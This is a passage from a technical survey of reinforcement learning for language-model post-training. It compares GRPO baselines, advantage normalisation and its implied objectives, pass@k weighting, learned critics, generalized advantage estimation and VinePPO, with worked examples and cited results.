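HA-DW raised the averages in every case, including with GSPO. DAPO's lead over GRPO is 0.3 to 1.4 points, and DAPO changes the limits on each update as well as the sampling. On one mathematics benchmark, HA-DW's gain over GRPO came from the hard problems, where accuracy was 3.4 points higher. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the history. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO averaged 46.5 in mathematics without HA-DW, between 47.8 and 48.1 with C fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and 48.7 with the running estimate.

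Yang and colleagues read the gain on hard problems as indirect evidence of the bias, but a change in the course of learning explains it at least as well. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems and directly varied the relative weight of right and wrong answers. Extra weight on right answers made entropy collapse, and the effect grew with the success rate. They recommend it only for prompts that the policy rarely solves, which is where HA-DW applies it. Extra weight on wrong answers sped up early learning, but later confined the change in the model's output weights largely to one direction and made its answers less varied.

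### Median centring in small groups

A leave-one-out baseline keeps the gradient correct on average, but it is still noisy when computed from two or four answers. One excellent answer can raise the mean so much that a decent answer falls below it and gets a negative advantage. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) calls this a sign flip. To measure how often it happens, Kim sampled 128 answers to each of 250 prompts, used them to set the reference sign of every advantage, and then recomputed the signs from random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 answers. Flips were most frequent with 2 and 4 answers, and less frequent when the baseline was the median instead of the mean.

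Kim's method samples G + 1 answers so that there is a middle score, which it uses as the baseline. The middle answer has an advantage of zero, so the update uses only the other G answers. The program also replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from the baseline. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| G | GRPO | Median centring |
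|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.90 | 83.54 |
| 4 | 81.34 | 84.01 |
| 8 | 84.53 | 84.60 |

The median version's gain is large for the smallest groups and gone by G = 8. This version always used one more answer than GRPO, which made training about 7 percent slower at G = 4. It also used a different scale. Because of these two differences, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. At G = 2, a comparison with GRPO using three answers would have been fairer.

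To show that the harm comes from sign flips, Kim reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training, and accuracy fell as the share of reversals rose. Random reversals are harsher than baseline noise. Reversing 5 percent of the advantages at random reduces the average gradient by a tenth, while noise in a leave-one-out baseline leaves it unchanged. Baseline noise also tends to flip advantages that were already close to zero.

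Using the median as the baseline changes the average gradient, because the median depends on the answer's own score in a way that no constant factor can correct. With graded scores, it can't reverse the order of two answers, since raising one score raises the median by at most the same amount, but it does shrink differences near the middle. With right-or-wrong scores, the median is the majority result. If most answers are wrong, only the right ones have a nonzero advantage, and if most are right, only the wrong ones do. The median is one case of the quantile baseline of Wu and colleagues, which works the same way. For three answers and no rescaling, the prompt's weight is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance of a right answer. This is 0.82 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5.

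Kim's scale causes a further problem here. In a group with an odd number of scores, more than half equal the median, so the median distance from it is zero, and the formula divides by just the tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. The method makes more sense for graded scores.

### When scores depend on the other answers

So far, each answer's score has depended only on that answer. Some developers want a model to give varied answers, so they reward each answer partly for how much it differs from the others in its group. The leave-one-out baseline then fails Williams's condition, because the other answers' scores now depend on the answer being evaluated.

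Suppose each of two answers to a prompt has a quality of 0.8 and earns a bonus of 1 if it differs from the other. Two different answers both score 1.8, and two identical ones both score 0.8. In each case both scores equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy never learns that different answers score higher.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove the general result. Let own(y) be the score that answer y can expect for itself and ext(y) the total score that the other G − 1 answers can expect when y is in their group. Up to a constant factor, the average update is

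E[(own(y) + α · ext(y)) · g(y)]

Maximising the group's average score requires α = 1. Using no baseline gives α = 0, because it ignores an answer's effect on the other answers' scores. The group mean and the leave-one-out baseline both give α = −1/(G − 1), because they subtract the others' average score. Lowering the other answers' scores therefore raises an answer's advantage, which is why Gao and colleagues compare GRPO to a tournament. For ordinary scores, ext(y) is the same for every y and drops out, as the earlier proof requires.

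A bonus for the difference between pairs of answers keeps a fraction (G − 2) / (2(G − 1)) of its proper weight. This fraction is zero for G = 2, a third for G = 4 and three sevenths for G = 8, and it never reaches a half. If the bonus is added to the quality, increasing it can restore the proper weight, for example by tripling it at G = 4, but not at G = 2, where the weight is zero. Increasing the bonus generally fails when the score is quality multiplied by difference.

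Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with what it adds to the group. With R as a set's total score, the advantage of answer k is

A_k = R(whole group) − (G / (G − 1)) · R(group without k)

The second term doesn't involve answer k, so it is a valid baseline. Suppose three answers each have a quality of 0.8, two are identical, and each answer's bonus is its average difference from the other two. The identical answers each score 1.3 and the third scores 1.8. GRPO's advantages are −0.17, −0.17 and +0.33, while Team-GRPO's are −1, −1 and +2. Part of that gap is due to scale, but the bonus still counts four times as much in Team-GRPO as in leave-one-out advantages, which have the matching scale.

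Computing R for the smaller groups takes almost no extra work if the score comes from pairwise comparisons the program has already made. If a judge has to rate each smaller group as a whole, computing R takes G more ratings. With groups of at least four, the gradient is also 1.1 to 2.1 times as noisy as with the leave-one-out baseline.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B, fixing their predictions before each experiment. In one, they rewarded the model for matching the spread of human answers to opinion-survey questions, with two samples per question. As predicted, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer. Squared error was 0.20 before training, 0.49 after GRPO and 0.08 after Team-GRPO. Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured concentration of the trained policies correlated at 0.995. Unlike ties and small-group noise, this failure can't be reduced with more prompts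 or training steps. Larger groups only bring α closer to zero, where training still doesn't account for each answer's effect on the others.

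## Dividing the advantage by the spread of scores

The original GRPO subtracts the group mean from each score and then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction only shrinks the average gradient by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. But the division scales each prompt's gradient by a factor that depends on how often the policy succeeds on that prompt, so training no longer maximises the average score.

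### The arcsine objective

Right-or-wrong scores with success rate p have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives an advantage of

√((1 − p)/p) for a right answer, and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one.

With one success in eight, these are about +2.65 and −0.38, compared with +0.875 and −0.125 before the division. With four successes in eight they are +1 and −1, compared with +0.5 and −0.5. (The GRPO code that Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and turns +2.65 into +2.47.)

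Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what this maximises. In a very large group, the measured standard deviation equals √(p(1 − p)), so the average update for a prompt is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Training therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the prompts instead of the average of p.

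The new curve is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 percent, or from 98 to 99 percent, adds about four times as much to the objective as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. Very hard and very easy prompts therefore gain weight relative to prompts that the policy solves half the time.

### How far the weights shift in a group of eight

Groups are small in practice, which limits the shift. The table gives each prompt's weight, which is its average update relative to the true gradient of p. Without the division, every prompt has a weight of 0.88 when groups have eight samples.

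| | p = 0.01 or 0.99 | p = 0.05 or 0.95 | p = 0.1 or 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large group | 10.05 | 4.59 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Group of 8 | 2.61 | 2.47 | 2.33 | 1.86 |

In a very large group, a prompt with a 1 percent success rate has five times the weight of one with a 50 percent success rate. In a group of eight, it has only 1.4 times the weight. At a success rate of p = 0.01, the formula gives a right answer an advantage of +9.95. But a group of eight with any right answer has a measured success rate of at least 1/8, so no right answer can get more than +2.65. Yang and colleagues, who studied bias within untied groups, count such shortfalls as bias and conclude that the division rescales the bias but does not remove it.

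Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update for a single group. If k of G answers are right, the update is

σ · (average gradient of the right answers − average gradient of the wrong answers), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Without the division, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. For one success in eight, σ is 0.33 and σ² is 0.11. For an even split, σ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25. The division therefore raises the one-in-eight group's multiplier from 44 to 66 percent of the evenly split group's.

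An evenly split group still produces a larger update than a 7–1 group after division by the standard deviation, provided the right and wrong gradients are equally far apart in both groups. The division only narrows the difference. This corrects a common description of the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that dividing by the small standard deviation of a 7–1 group gives nearly decided prompts more influence than contested ones. The lone answer in such a group does get a large advantage, but the other seven get small ones, and the root-mean-square advantage is 1 in every untied group.

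Bay and Yearick also estimated the shift on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. Very easy and very hard problems account for 24.7 percent of the total gradient under the arcsine objective, compared with 13.9 percent under plain p. According to the table above, the shift would be smaller with groups of eight.

They also recommend group sizes. A group of 11 answers gives 95 percent of the large-group update at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.05 reaching 95 percent takes 69 answers, and a group of eight gives only 54 percent. These figures matter only to someone who wants the arcsine objective. Without the division, a small group gives a noisier update on hard prompts but does not underweight them.

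### Small differences become large advantages

With graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a trivial difference in score into a large advantage. Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699, and four answers to another 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The best answers are 0.001 and 0.4 above their group means, and the standard deviations are about 0.0007 and 0.28, so both best answers get an advantage of about +1.41. If the reward model's scores are only accurate to 0.01, the first group's ranking is noise, yet it changes the policy about as much as the second group's.

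Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it has to be large to help here. Lambert's code uses 0.0001, which would lower the first group's +1.41 only to about +1.24. A constant of 0.1 would lower it to about +0.01 and the second group's to +1.04. Davis and Recht show that, for right-or-wrong scores, the objective moves from the arcsine back towards p as the constant grows.

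Right-or-wrong scores can't differ by a tiny amount, but they can be mistaken. If a checker wrongly accepts one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, which is 2.65 times that of a right answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, the ratio would be 1.75.

### Dropping the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) called the shift in weights a "question-level difficulty bias". Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), keeps the group mean but doesn't divide by the spread of scores. The shift is a bias only if the goal is the average success rate, and if the goal were the arcsine objective, Dr. GRPO would be the biased method.

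Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's update by the number of tokens in the answer. With that division, GRPO gives each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer, which favours long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer during training, as one would expect from removing the length term alone.

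Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training with Dr. GRPO on eight A100 GPUs. Training can therefore work well without dividing by the spread of scores, but this result does not show how much that division had hurt performance, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which Llama3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to express its uncertainty faithfully with and without the division, and the rest of the setup stayed the same. Removing the division raised the results by 0.06 on average across tasks. This is one model on an unusual task, so the result is only weak evidence about mathematics or programming.

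### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

A program can also divide every advantage in the batch by a single standard deviation computed over all the batch's answers, as REINFORCE++ (Hu et al., 2025) does. If the two groups above make up the whole batch, the eight differences from the group means have a standard deviation of 0.2. The best answers in the two groups get advantages of +0.005 and +2.0, so the second is still 400 times the first.

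In a large batch, one answer hardly affects the divisor, so dividing by it acts like a change in the learning rate. All the prompts keep their relative weights, and the average gradient points in almost the same direction as without the division. The divisor does change between batches, and if most groups in a batch are tied, the spread is small and the advantages in the other groups grow.

Many PPO implementations do something similar, called advantage whitening. They subtract the mean advantage and divide by the standard deviation, both computed over every token of every answer in the batch. Lambert argues that without whitening, batches with uniformly high or low rewards could produce outsized gradients. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, object that whitening amplifies noise once the policy is nearly optimal and can reverse an advantage's sign.

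In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison. They tested dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of scores for each prompt, dividing by the standard deviation across the batch, and not dividing. They chose the batch version for their recipe, ScaleRL, because it was "theoretically sound and marginally better".

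The comparison was part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since extended. The study modelled the reward R reached after an amount of computation C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling, B controls how efficiently training approaches it, and C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain. Fitting this curve separates a method that learns faster from one that ends up higher, which a comparison at a single point in training can't do. A marginal difference in such a study is evidence that the choice among the three matters little, at least for the models and problems it used.

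### Weights for pass@k and maximum likelihood

The division by the standard deviation treats hard and easy prompts alike. Other methods deliberately favour hard ones. Some of them aim at pass@k. For a prompt with success rate p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p. For k = 8, the weight on ∇p is about 7.5 at p = 0.01 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. The weight is small at p = 0.5 because eight attempts almost always include a right answer already.

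Decugis and colleagues describe a direct way to estimate this gradient, from Tang and colleagues (2025). The program samples k answers and gives the group a score of 1 if any of them is right and 0 otherwise. An answer's advantage is the group's score minus the score the group would have without that answer. The advantage is therefore 1 for an answer that is the only right one in its group and 0 for every other answer. The average update is exactly the gradient of pass@k, but most groups contribute nothing. With k = 8, a group contains exactly one right answer 38 percent of the time at p = 0.1 and 3 percent of the time at p = 0.5.

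Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the group mean as the baseline, so wrong answers still get negative advantages. They multiply the advantages by a factor that shrinks as the group's success rate rises, and divide them by the standard deviation of pass@k. In a large group, the objective is therefore the same arcsine function, with pass@k in place of p.

MaxRL, by Tajwar and colleagues (2026), divides by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. With one success in eight, the right answer gets an advantage of +7 and each wrong one gets −1. In a large group, the weight on a prompt is 1/p, where p is the model's probability of answering it correctly, and the objective is log p. If a prompt has only one right answer, log p is the log-likelihood of that answer, which is what ordinary supervised learning maximises. Davis and Recht caution that this interpretation does not hold when many answers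 count as right.

The logarithm is also closely related to pass@k. Since 1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, its gradient is

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + (1/2) · ∇ pass@2 + (1/3) · ∇ pass@3 + …

A group of eight gives only the first seven terms, so the weight is at most 7. Davis and Recht show that a simpler procedure, averaging the gradients of the correct answers and ignoring the wrong ones, gives nearly the same objective.

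The table compares these weights for groups of eight.

| Method | Large-group objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | p | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Divide by standard deviation | 2 arcsin(√p) | 2.61 | 2.33 | 1.86 | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| Divide by variance | log(p / (1 − p)) | 7.80 | 6.33 | 3.97 | 6.33 | 7.80 |
| Divide by group mean (MaxRL) | log p | 6.79 | 5.22 | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
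| Lone right answer (pass@8) | 1 − (1 − p)^8 | 7.46 | 3.83 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### Tests of the hard-prompt weights

Decugis and colleagues also compared several weightings of hard and easy prompts in their programming experiments. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 25,000 competition problems. They adjusted each method's learning rate to the size of its largest advantages so that step size would not decide the result. The method they call GRPO uses the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the experiments do not test that division.

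Their own static weighting, Power α, multiplies each advantage by (1 − p)^(α−1), with p estimated from the sampled answers. Up to a constant, this is the derivative of pass@α, so training with Power 2 targets pass@2 but still learns from wrong answers. The table shows results on 454 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

| Method | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
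|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no baseline | 29.4 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Group mean, no division | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Lone right answer (pass@8) | 33.8 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Power 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

On the smaller model, a moderate preference for hard problems raised both pass@1 and pass@100 by about 3 points, although the pass@1 figures have reported standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.4. The pass@8 method's extreme preference for hard problems lowered both, although it might have been expected to raise pass@100.

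On the larger model, Power 2 did slightly worse than the plain group mean. It did far worse on mathematics, which was not part of the training, with pass@1 falling from 58.4 to 41.2 on AIME 2024 and from 46.1 to 27.4 on AIME 2025. The weighting that works best for one model can therefore work poorly for another.

Decugis and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between information and noise. The difference between the average gradient for right answers and the average for wrong answers has a variance proportional to 1/(G · p(1 − p)), so it is noisiest when one kind of answer is rare. If prompts of every difficulty are equally informative, the best multiplier for that difference is proportional to p(1 − p), which is what the plain group mean gives. Extra weight on hard prompts helps only if they are more informative. They estimate that when the policy solves about half its problems, Power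 3 is justified only if hard problems are at least 2.25 times as informative as the average one.

Their method FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) changes the weighting during training. It sets α to 3(1 − p̂)/(2p̂), limited to between 1 and 3, where p̂ is a running average of the success rate. α is 3 at p̂ = 0.3, 1.5 at 0.5, and 1 from 0.6 upward, which removes the preference for hard prompts. When the policy's entropy drops below a target, FADE also increases the penalties on wrong answers.

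FADE reached its best pass@1 about 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting did on the smaller model, and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. Entropy collapsed when Decugis and colleagues removed the penalty adjustment, and the answers became less varied when they removed the difficulty adjustment. The gains therefore depend on both adjustments and are not evidence for difficulty weighting alone.

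### The case for keeping the division

Dividing by the group's own standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the scores' units. If a program mixes prompts graded from 0 to 1 with prompts graded from 0 to 100, the second kind would otherwise have advantages about 100 times as large. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation doesn't fix this, because it divides both kinds by the same number. A developer could rescale each grader's scores in advance, but that requires knowing their typical spread.

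The division also speeds up learning on prompts that the policy rarely solves. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy like Williams's yes-or-no example. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Larger steps could explain part of the difference, since in a group of eight the division more than doubles the weight of every prompt, even those with p = 0.5. In a language model, however, prompts share parameters, so extra weight on some can hurt the others, as the mathematics results for Power 2 suggest.

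Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any objective in the table of weights to plain p. They expect the best one to vary by task, much as the best loss function does in classification. Every objective in the table rises with p, so they all rank policies in the same order for a single prompt. A policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would also maximise all of them at once. The choice matters when prompts compete for the same parameters or training stops early.

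### What developers use

Developers of open-weight models use different combinations of baseline and scaling. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues give a GRPO formula that subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 with a critic initialised from the reward model, according to Lambert.

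MiniMax introduced the CISPO loss function with its M1 model in 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents CISPO as subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and gives a matching setting for TRL, a software library for this kind of training. The loss does not require that scaling, and Khatri and colleagues treat the loss and the scaling as separate choices. Their recipe combines CISPO with division by the batch's standard deviation. It gives an advantage of zero to groups whose responses all have the same score, which implies that it subtracts each group's own mean.

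## Learned value functions and advantages for single steps

A baseline computed from a group mean or a prompt's past scores is the same for the whole answer, so when the answer gets a single score at the end, every token gets the same advantage. A critic is a second network that predicts the final score from the prompt and the tokens so far. Its prediction changes as the answer develops, so good and bad steps in the same answer can get different advantages.

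### Training a critic

The critic is usually a copy of the language model with a different last layer, which outputs one number instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers often start it from the policy's initial weights, or from the reward model if there is one (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024, *VinePPO*).

Training is ordinary regression. After the policy has written a batch of answers and the grader has scored them, the program adjusts the critic's parameters φ to minimise the average over all tokens of

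(V_φ(s_t) − G_t)²

If the only reward is a score at the end and there is no discount, the return G_t at every token equals the final score. If the policy solves a problem from a half-finished solution 70 percent of the time, the critic's targets there are a mixture of ones and zeros, and a prediction of 0.7 minimises the squared error. In practice the policy almost never generates the same long opening twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

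An implementation must compute the advantages before it updates the critic on the same batch, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The code for Stein control variates, which Tucker and colleagues examined, updated the critic first.

### The temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference error is the change in the prediction over one step, plus any reward received during it:

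δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

The value after the last step is zero, so the last error is the final score minus the last prediction.

If V is the true state value, r_t + γ · V(s_(t+1)) averages to the action value Q, so δ_t averages to the advantage. For a language model that writes without interruption, the chosen token fully determines the next state, so δ_t equals the advantage exactly. A perfect critic would therefore give the effect of each token as soon as the policy had written it. Any error in a real critic carries directly into the estimate. Using a prediction in place of the rest of the return is called bootstrapping.

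### Generalized advantage estimation

The program can also wait for several steps before it falls back on a prediction. Waiting for k steps gives

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) · r_(t+k−1) + γ^k · V(s_(t+k)) − V(s_t)

This equals δ_t + γ · δ_(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) · δ_(t+k−1), because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages these estimates for all k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

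A_t = (1 − λ) · (A⁽¹⁾ + λ · A⁽²⁾ + λ² · A⁽³⁾ + …)

The error δ_(t+l) appears in every estimate that waits for more than l steps. Its total weight from λ is (1 − λ) · (λ^l + λ^(l+1) + …), which is λ^l, so the average simplifies to

A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + …

The program can compute the advantages backwards from the end of the answer, since A_t = δ_t + γλ · A_(t+1). The advantage is δ_t when λ = 0 and the return minus the prediction, G_t − V(s_t), when λ = 1. Schulman and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work and present the analysis as their own contribution.

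### A three-step answer

Suppose an answer has three steps and a final score of 1, with no discount, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 before the three steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value before the step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.05 | +0.7 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

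At λ = 0.5, step 3 keeps its error of 0.7, step 2 gets −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.05, and step 1 gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

Changing λ alone can reverse the sign of the second step's advantage. If λ is below 3/7, the advantage is negative because the predicted score fell from 0.6 to 0.3, and training makes the step less likely. Above 3/7, the correct answer outweighs that fall, and training makes the step more likely.

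If the predictions are accurate, step 2 was a mistake that the policy recovered from. At λ = 1, the same step would get +0.4 in the 30 percent of continuations that succeed and −0.6 in the 70 percent that fail. These average to the true advantage of −0.3, so the +0.4 is noise. If the critic was wrong and the true value after step 2 was 0.9, the true advantage is +0.3. The average at λ = 1 is again correct, but at λ = 0 the estimate stays at −0.3 no matter how many samples are taken.

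### What λ trades off

For a score R at the end of T steps and no discount, one can rearrange the GAE formula as

A_t = λ^(T−t) · R + (1 − λ) · [V(s_(t+1)) + λ · V(s_(t+2)) + … + λ^(T−t−1) · V(s_T)] − V(s_t)

The subtracted V(s_t) depends only on earlier tokens, so it is a valid baseline even if it is inaccurate. The predictions in the brackets also depend on the token being evaluated, so their errors act like an action-dependent baseline without its correction term and generally bias the gradient. At λ = 1 the bracketed part disappears, which removes this bias.

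At λ = 1, a critic gives the same average gradient as a leave-one-out baseline and can change only the noise, though it can reduce the noise a lot. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and that halfway through, half of its partial solutions have a value of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The score has a variance of 0.25 around the prompt's average of 0.5, but only 0.09 around the correct values of the partial solutions.

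This also explains how methods that give every token the same advantage can learn long solutions, since the misplaced credit averages out. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose that the backward pass through the attention layers carries value information too. Their result is exact for a continuous version of token sampling and approximate for real tokens.

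Schulman and colleagues tested λ on simulated control tasks. For balancing a pole on a cart, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results, averaged over 21 random seeds. For a walking biped, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99 over nine seeds. They found the bias at λ = 0 prohibitive. For a biped learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well.

### Why long answers are hard

Those walking robots received a reward at every step, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives its only score. That score's weight in a token's advantage is λ raised to the number of tokens that follow it.

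| λ | 100 later tokens | 1,000 later tokens | 8,192 later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.999888 | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At λ = 0.95, the score contributes almost nothing to the advantages of the first tokens in a long solution. Their advantages come from changes in the critic's predictions instead. Those predictions are least accurate at the start of training because the critic's new last layer is initialized randomly.

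The usual training target can prolong the problem. As Qi and colleagues point out, many programs train the critic towards A_t + V(s_t), computed with the same λ as the policy's advantages. For early tokens in a long answer, that target consists almost entirely of the critic's own previous predictions, so the score affects its predictions for those tokens slowly.

Some evidence against critics comes from this unfavourable setting. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *Le Critique* that several studies compared λ = 1 only with values so low that the final score had little influence, and that DeepSeek's R1 paper compared 1 with 0.95. Yang and colleagues find in their survey that nearly all current methods for language models use the full return, and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored.

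### Measuring values with extra rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked a critic directly in 2024. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. To estimate the true value at each reasoning step, they had the policy complete the solution 256 times from that step and averaged the scores.

They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this average. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 percent. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, which they attribute to early steps resembling the training data more closely. In a second test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

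The same critics scored well on the usual measure, explained variance, with values between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the return's variance around the prediction to its total variance. The two findings are compatible because a critic can reach a high explained variance by identifying easy prompts and nearly finished solutions, but choosing between next steps requires it to detect small differences. In their data, most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

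VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, it samples nine completions of the partial solution from the current policy and uses their average score as the value. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and all the step's tokens share that advantage. For the last step, the final score replaces the value after it. VinePPO uses the completions only to estimate values. Because they come from the current policy, the gradient is correct on average even with one completion per step.

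Averaging right-or-wrong scores over nine completions gives a coarse estimate. The closest it can come to 0.5 is 4/9 or 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. VinePPO still met the accuracy criterion 70 to 90 percent of the time, which is possible only because many partial solutions almost always succeed or almost always fail.

Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller RhoMath 1.1B. On the same hardware, VinePPO nevertheless reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and about a third for the smaller. It also avoided the 112 gigabytes of GPU memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser need. It beat GRPO and the leave-one-out method on both models, but it may have used more computation, because the comparison matched only the number of training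 answers and did not count VinePPO's extra completions.

### Step-level groups for agents

When an agent acts in a web browser or a simulated house, separate attempts at a task often pass through the same page or room, so the actions taken there can be compared without sampling extra completions. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), introduced by Feng and colleagues in 2025, samples a group of attempts at one task, finds the environment states that occur more than once, and groups the actions taken from each of those states. It then compares the discounted returns that followed the actions in each group and adds the resulting step-level advantage to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt.

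Suppose three attempts reach the same search page. Two open the first result and succeed, and one opens an advertisement and fails. If we ignore the discount and don't divide by the standard deviation, the mean is 2/3, so opening the first result gets an advantage of +1/3 and opening the advertisement gets −2/3. An attempt that failed later for an unrelated reason can still get credit for a good early choice if other attempts from the same state did worse.

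The method requires states to recur, and in free-form reasoning they almost never do. An action from a state that occurs only once has no other action to be compared with. Two attempts on the same page may also have different histories in their prompts, so the method treats them as being in the same situation when the situations may differ for the policy. An attempt that revisits a state enters that state's group more than once, and the later return then depends on the earlier action, which breaks Williams's condition.

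### VC-PPO and VAPO

Two methods from 2025 kept the critic but trained and used it differently. According to Qi and colleagues, VC-PPO, by Yuan and colleagues, pretrains the critic before the policy starts to change, which reduces the initial error. It also sets λ = 1 for the critic, so that the critic can learn from the final score itself, and uses a lower λ for the policy's advantages to reduce noise.

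VAPO, by Yue and colleagues, combines these ideas with other techniques for long answers, including a λ that depends on the answer's length L:

λ = 1 − 1 / (αL)

The final score's weight in the first token's advantage is then about e^(−1/α) regardless of length, which is about 8 percent for α = 0.4 and 51 percent for α = 1.5. With a fixed λ = 0.99, the weight would be 37 percent at 100 tokens and almost zero at 1,000.

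### Best Practice Critic Optimization

In 2026, Qi and colleagues looked for the remaining causes of instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, with 1,024 answers in each of 1,500 iterations. A sound method should achieve a training score near 100 percent on such a small set, so a lower score indicates a fault in the optimisation. They changed the standard critic-based recipe one component at a time and kept each change.

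The first change was to the limit on each policy update. PPO, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, collapsed even at λ = 1. A variant that limits the change in the probability itself was stable at λ = 1 but became unstable at λ = 0.99, so the critic was tested at that setting.

The second change restricted the predictions. Scores in this test are 0 or 1, but an ordinary last layer can output any number. If it predicts 1.4, a right answer gets an advantage of −0.4 at λ = 1. Qi and colleagues convert the layer's output z to

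V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z) / π)

which always lies between the lowest and highest possible scores. With this change, the training score approached 100 percent.

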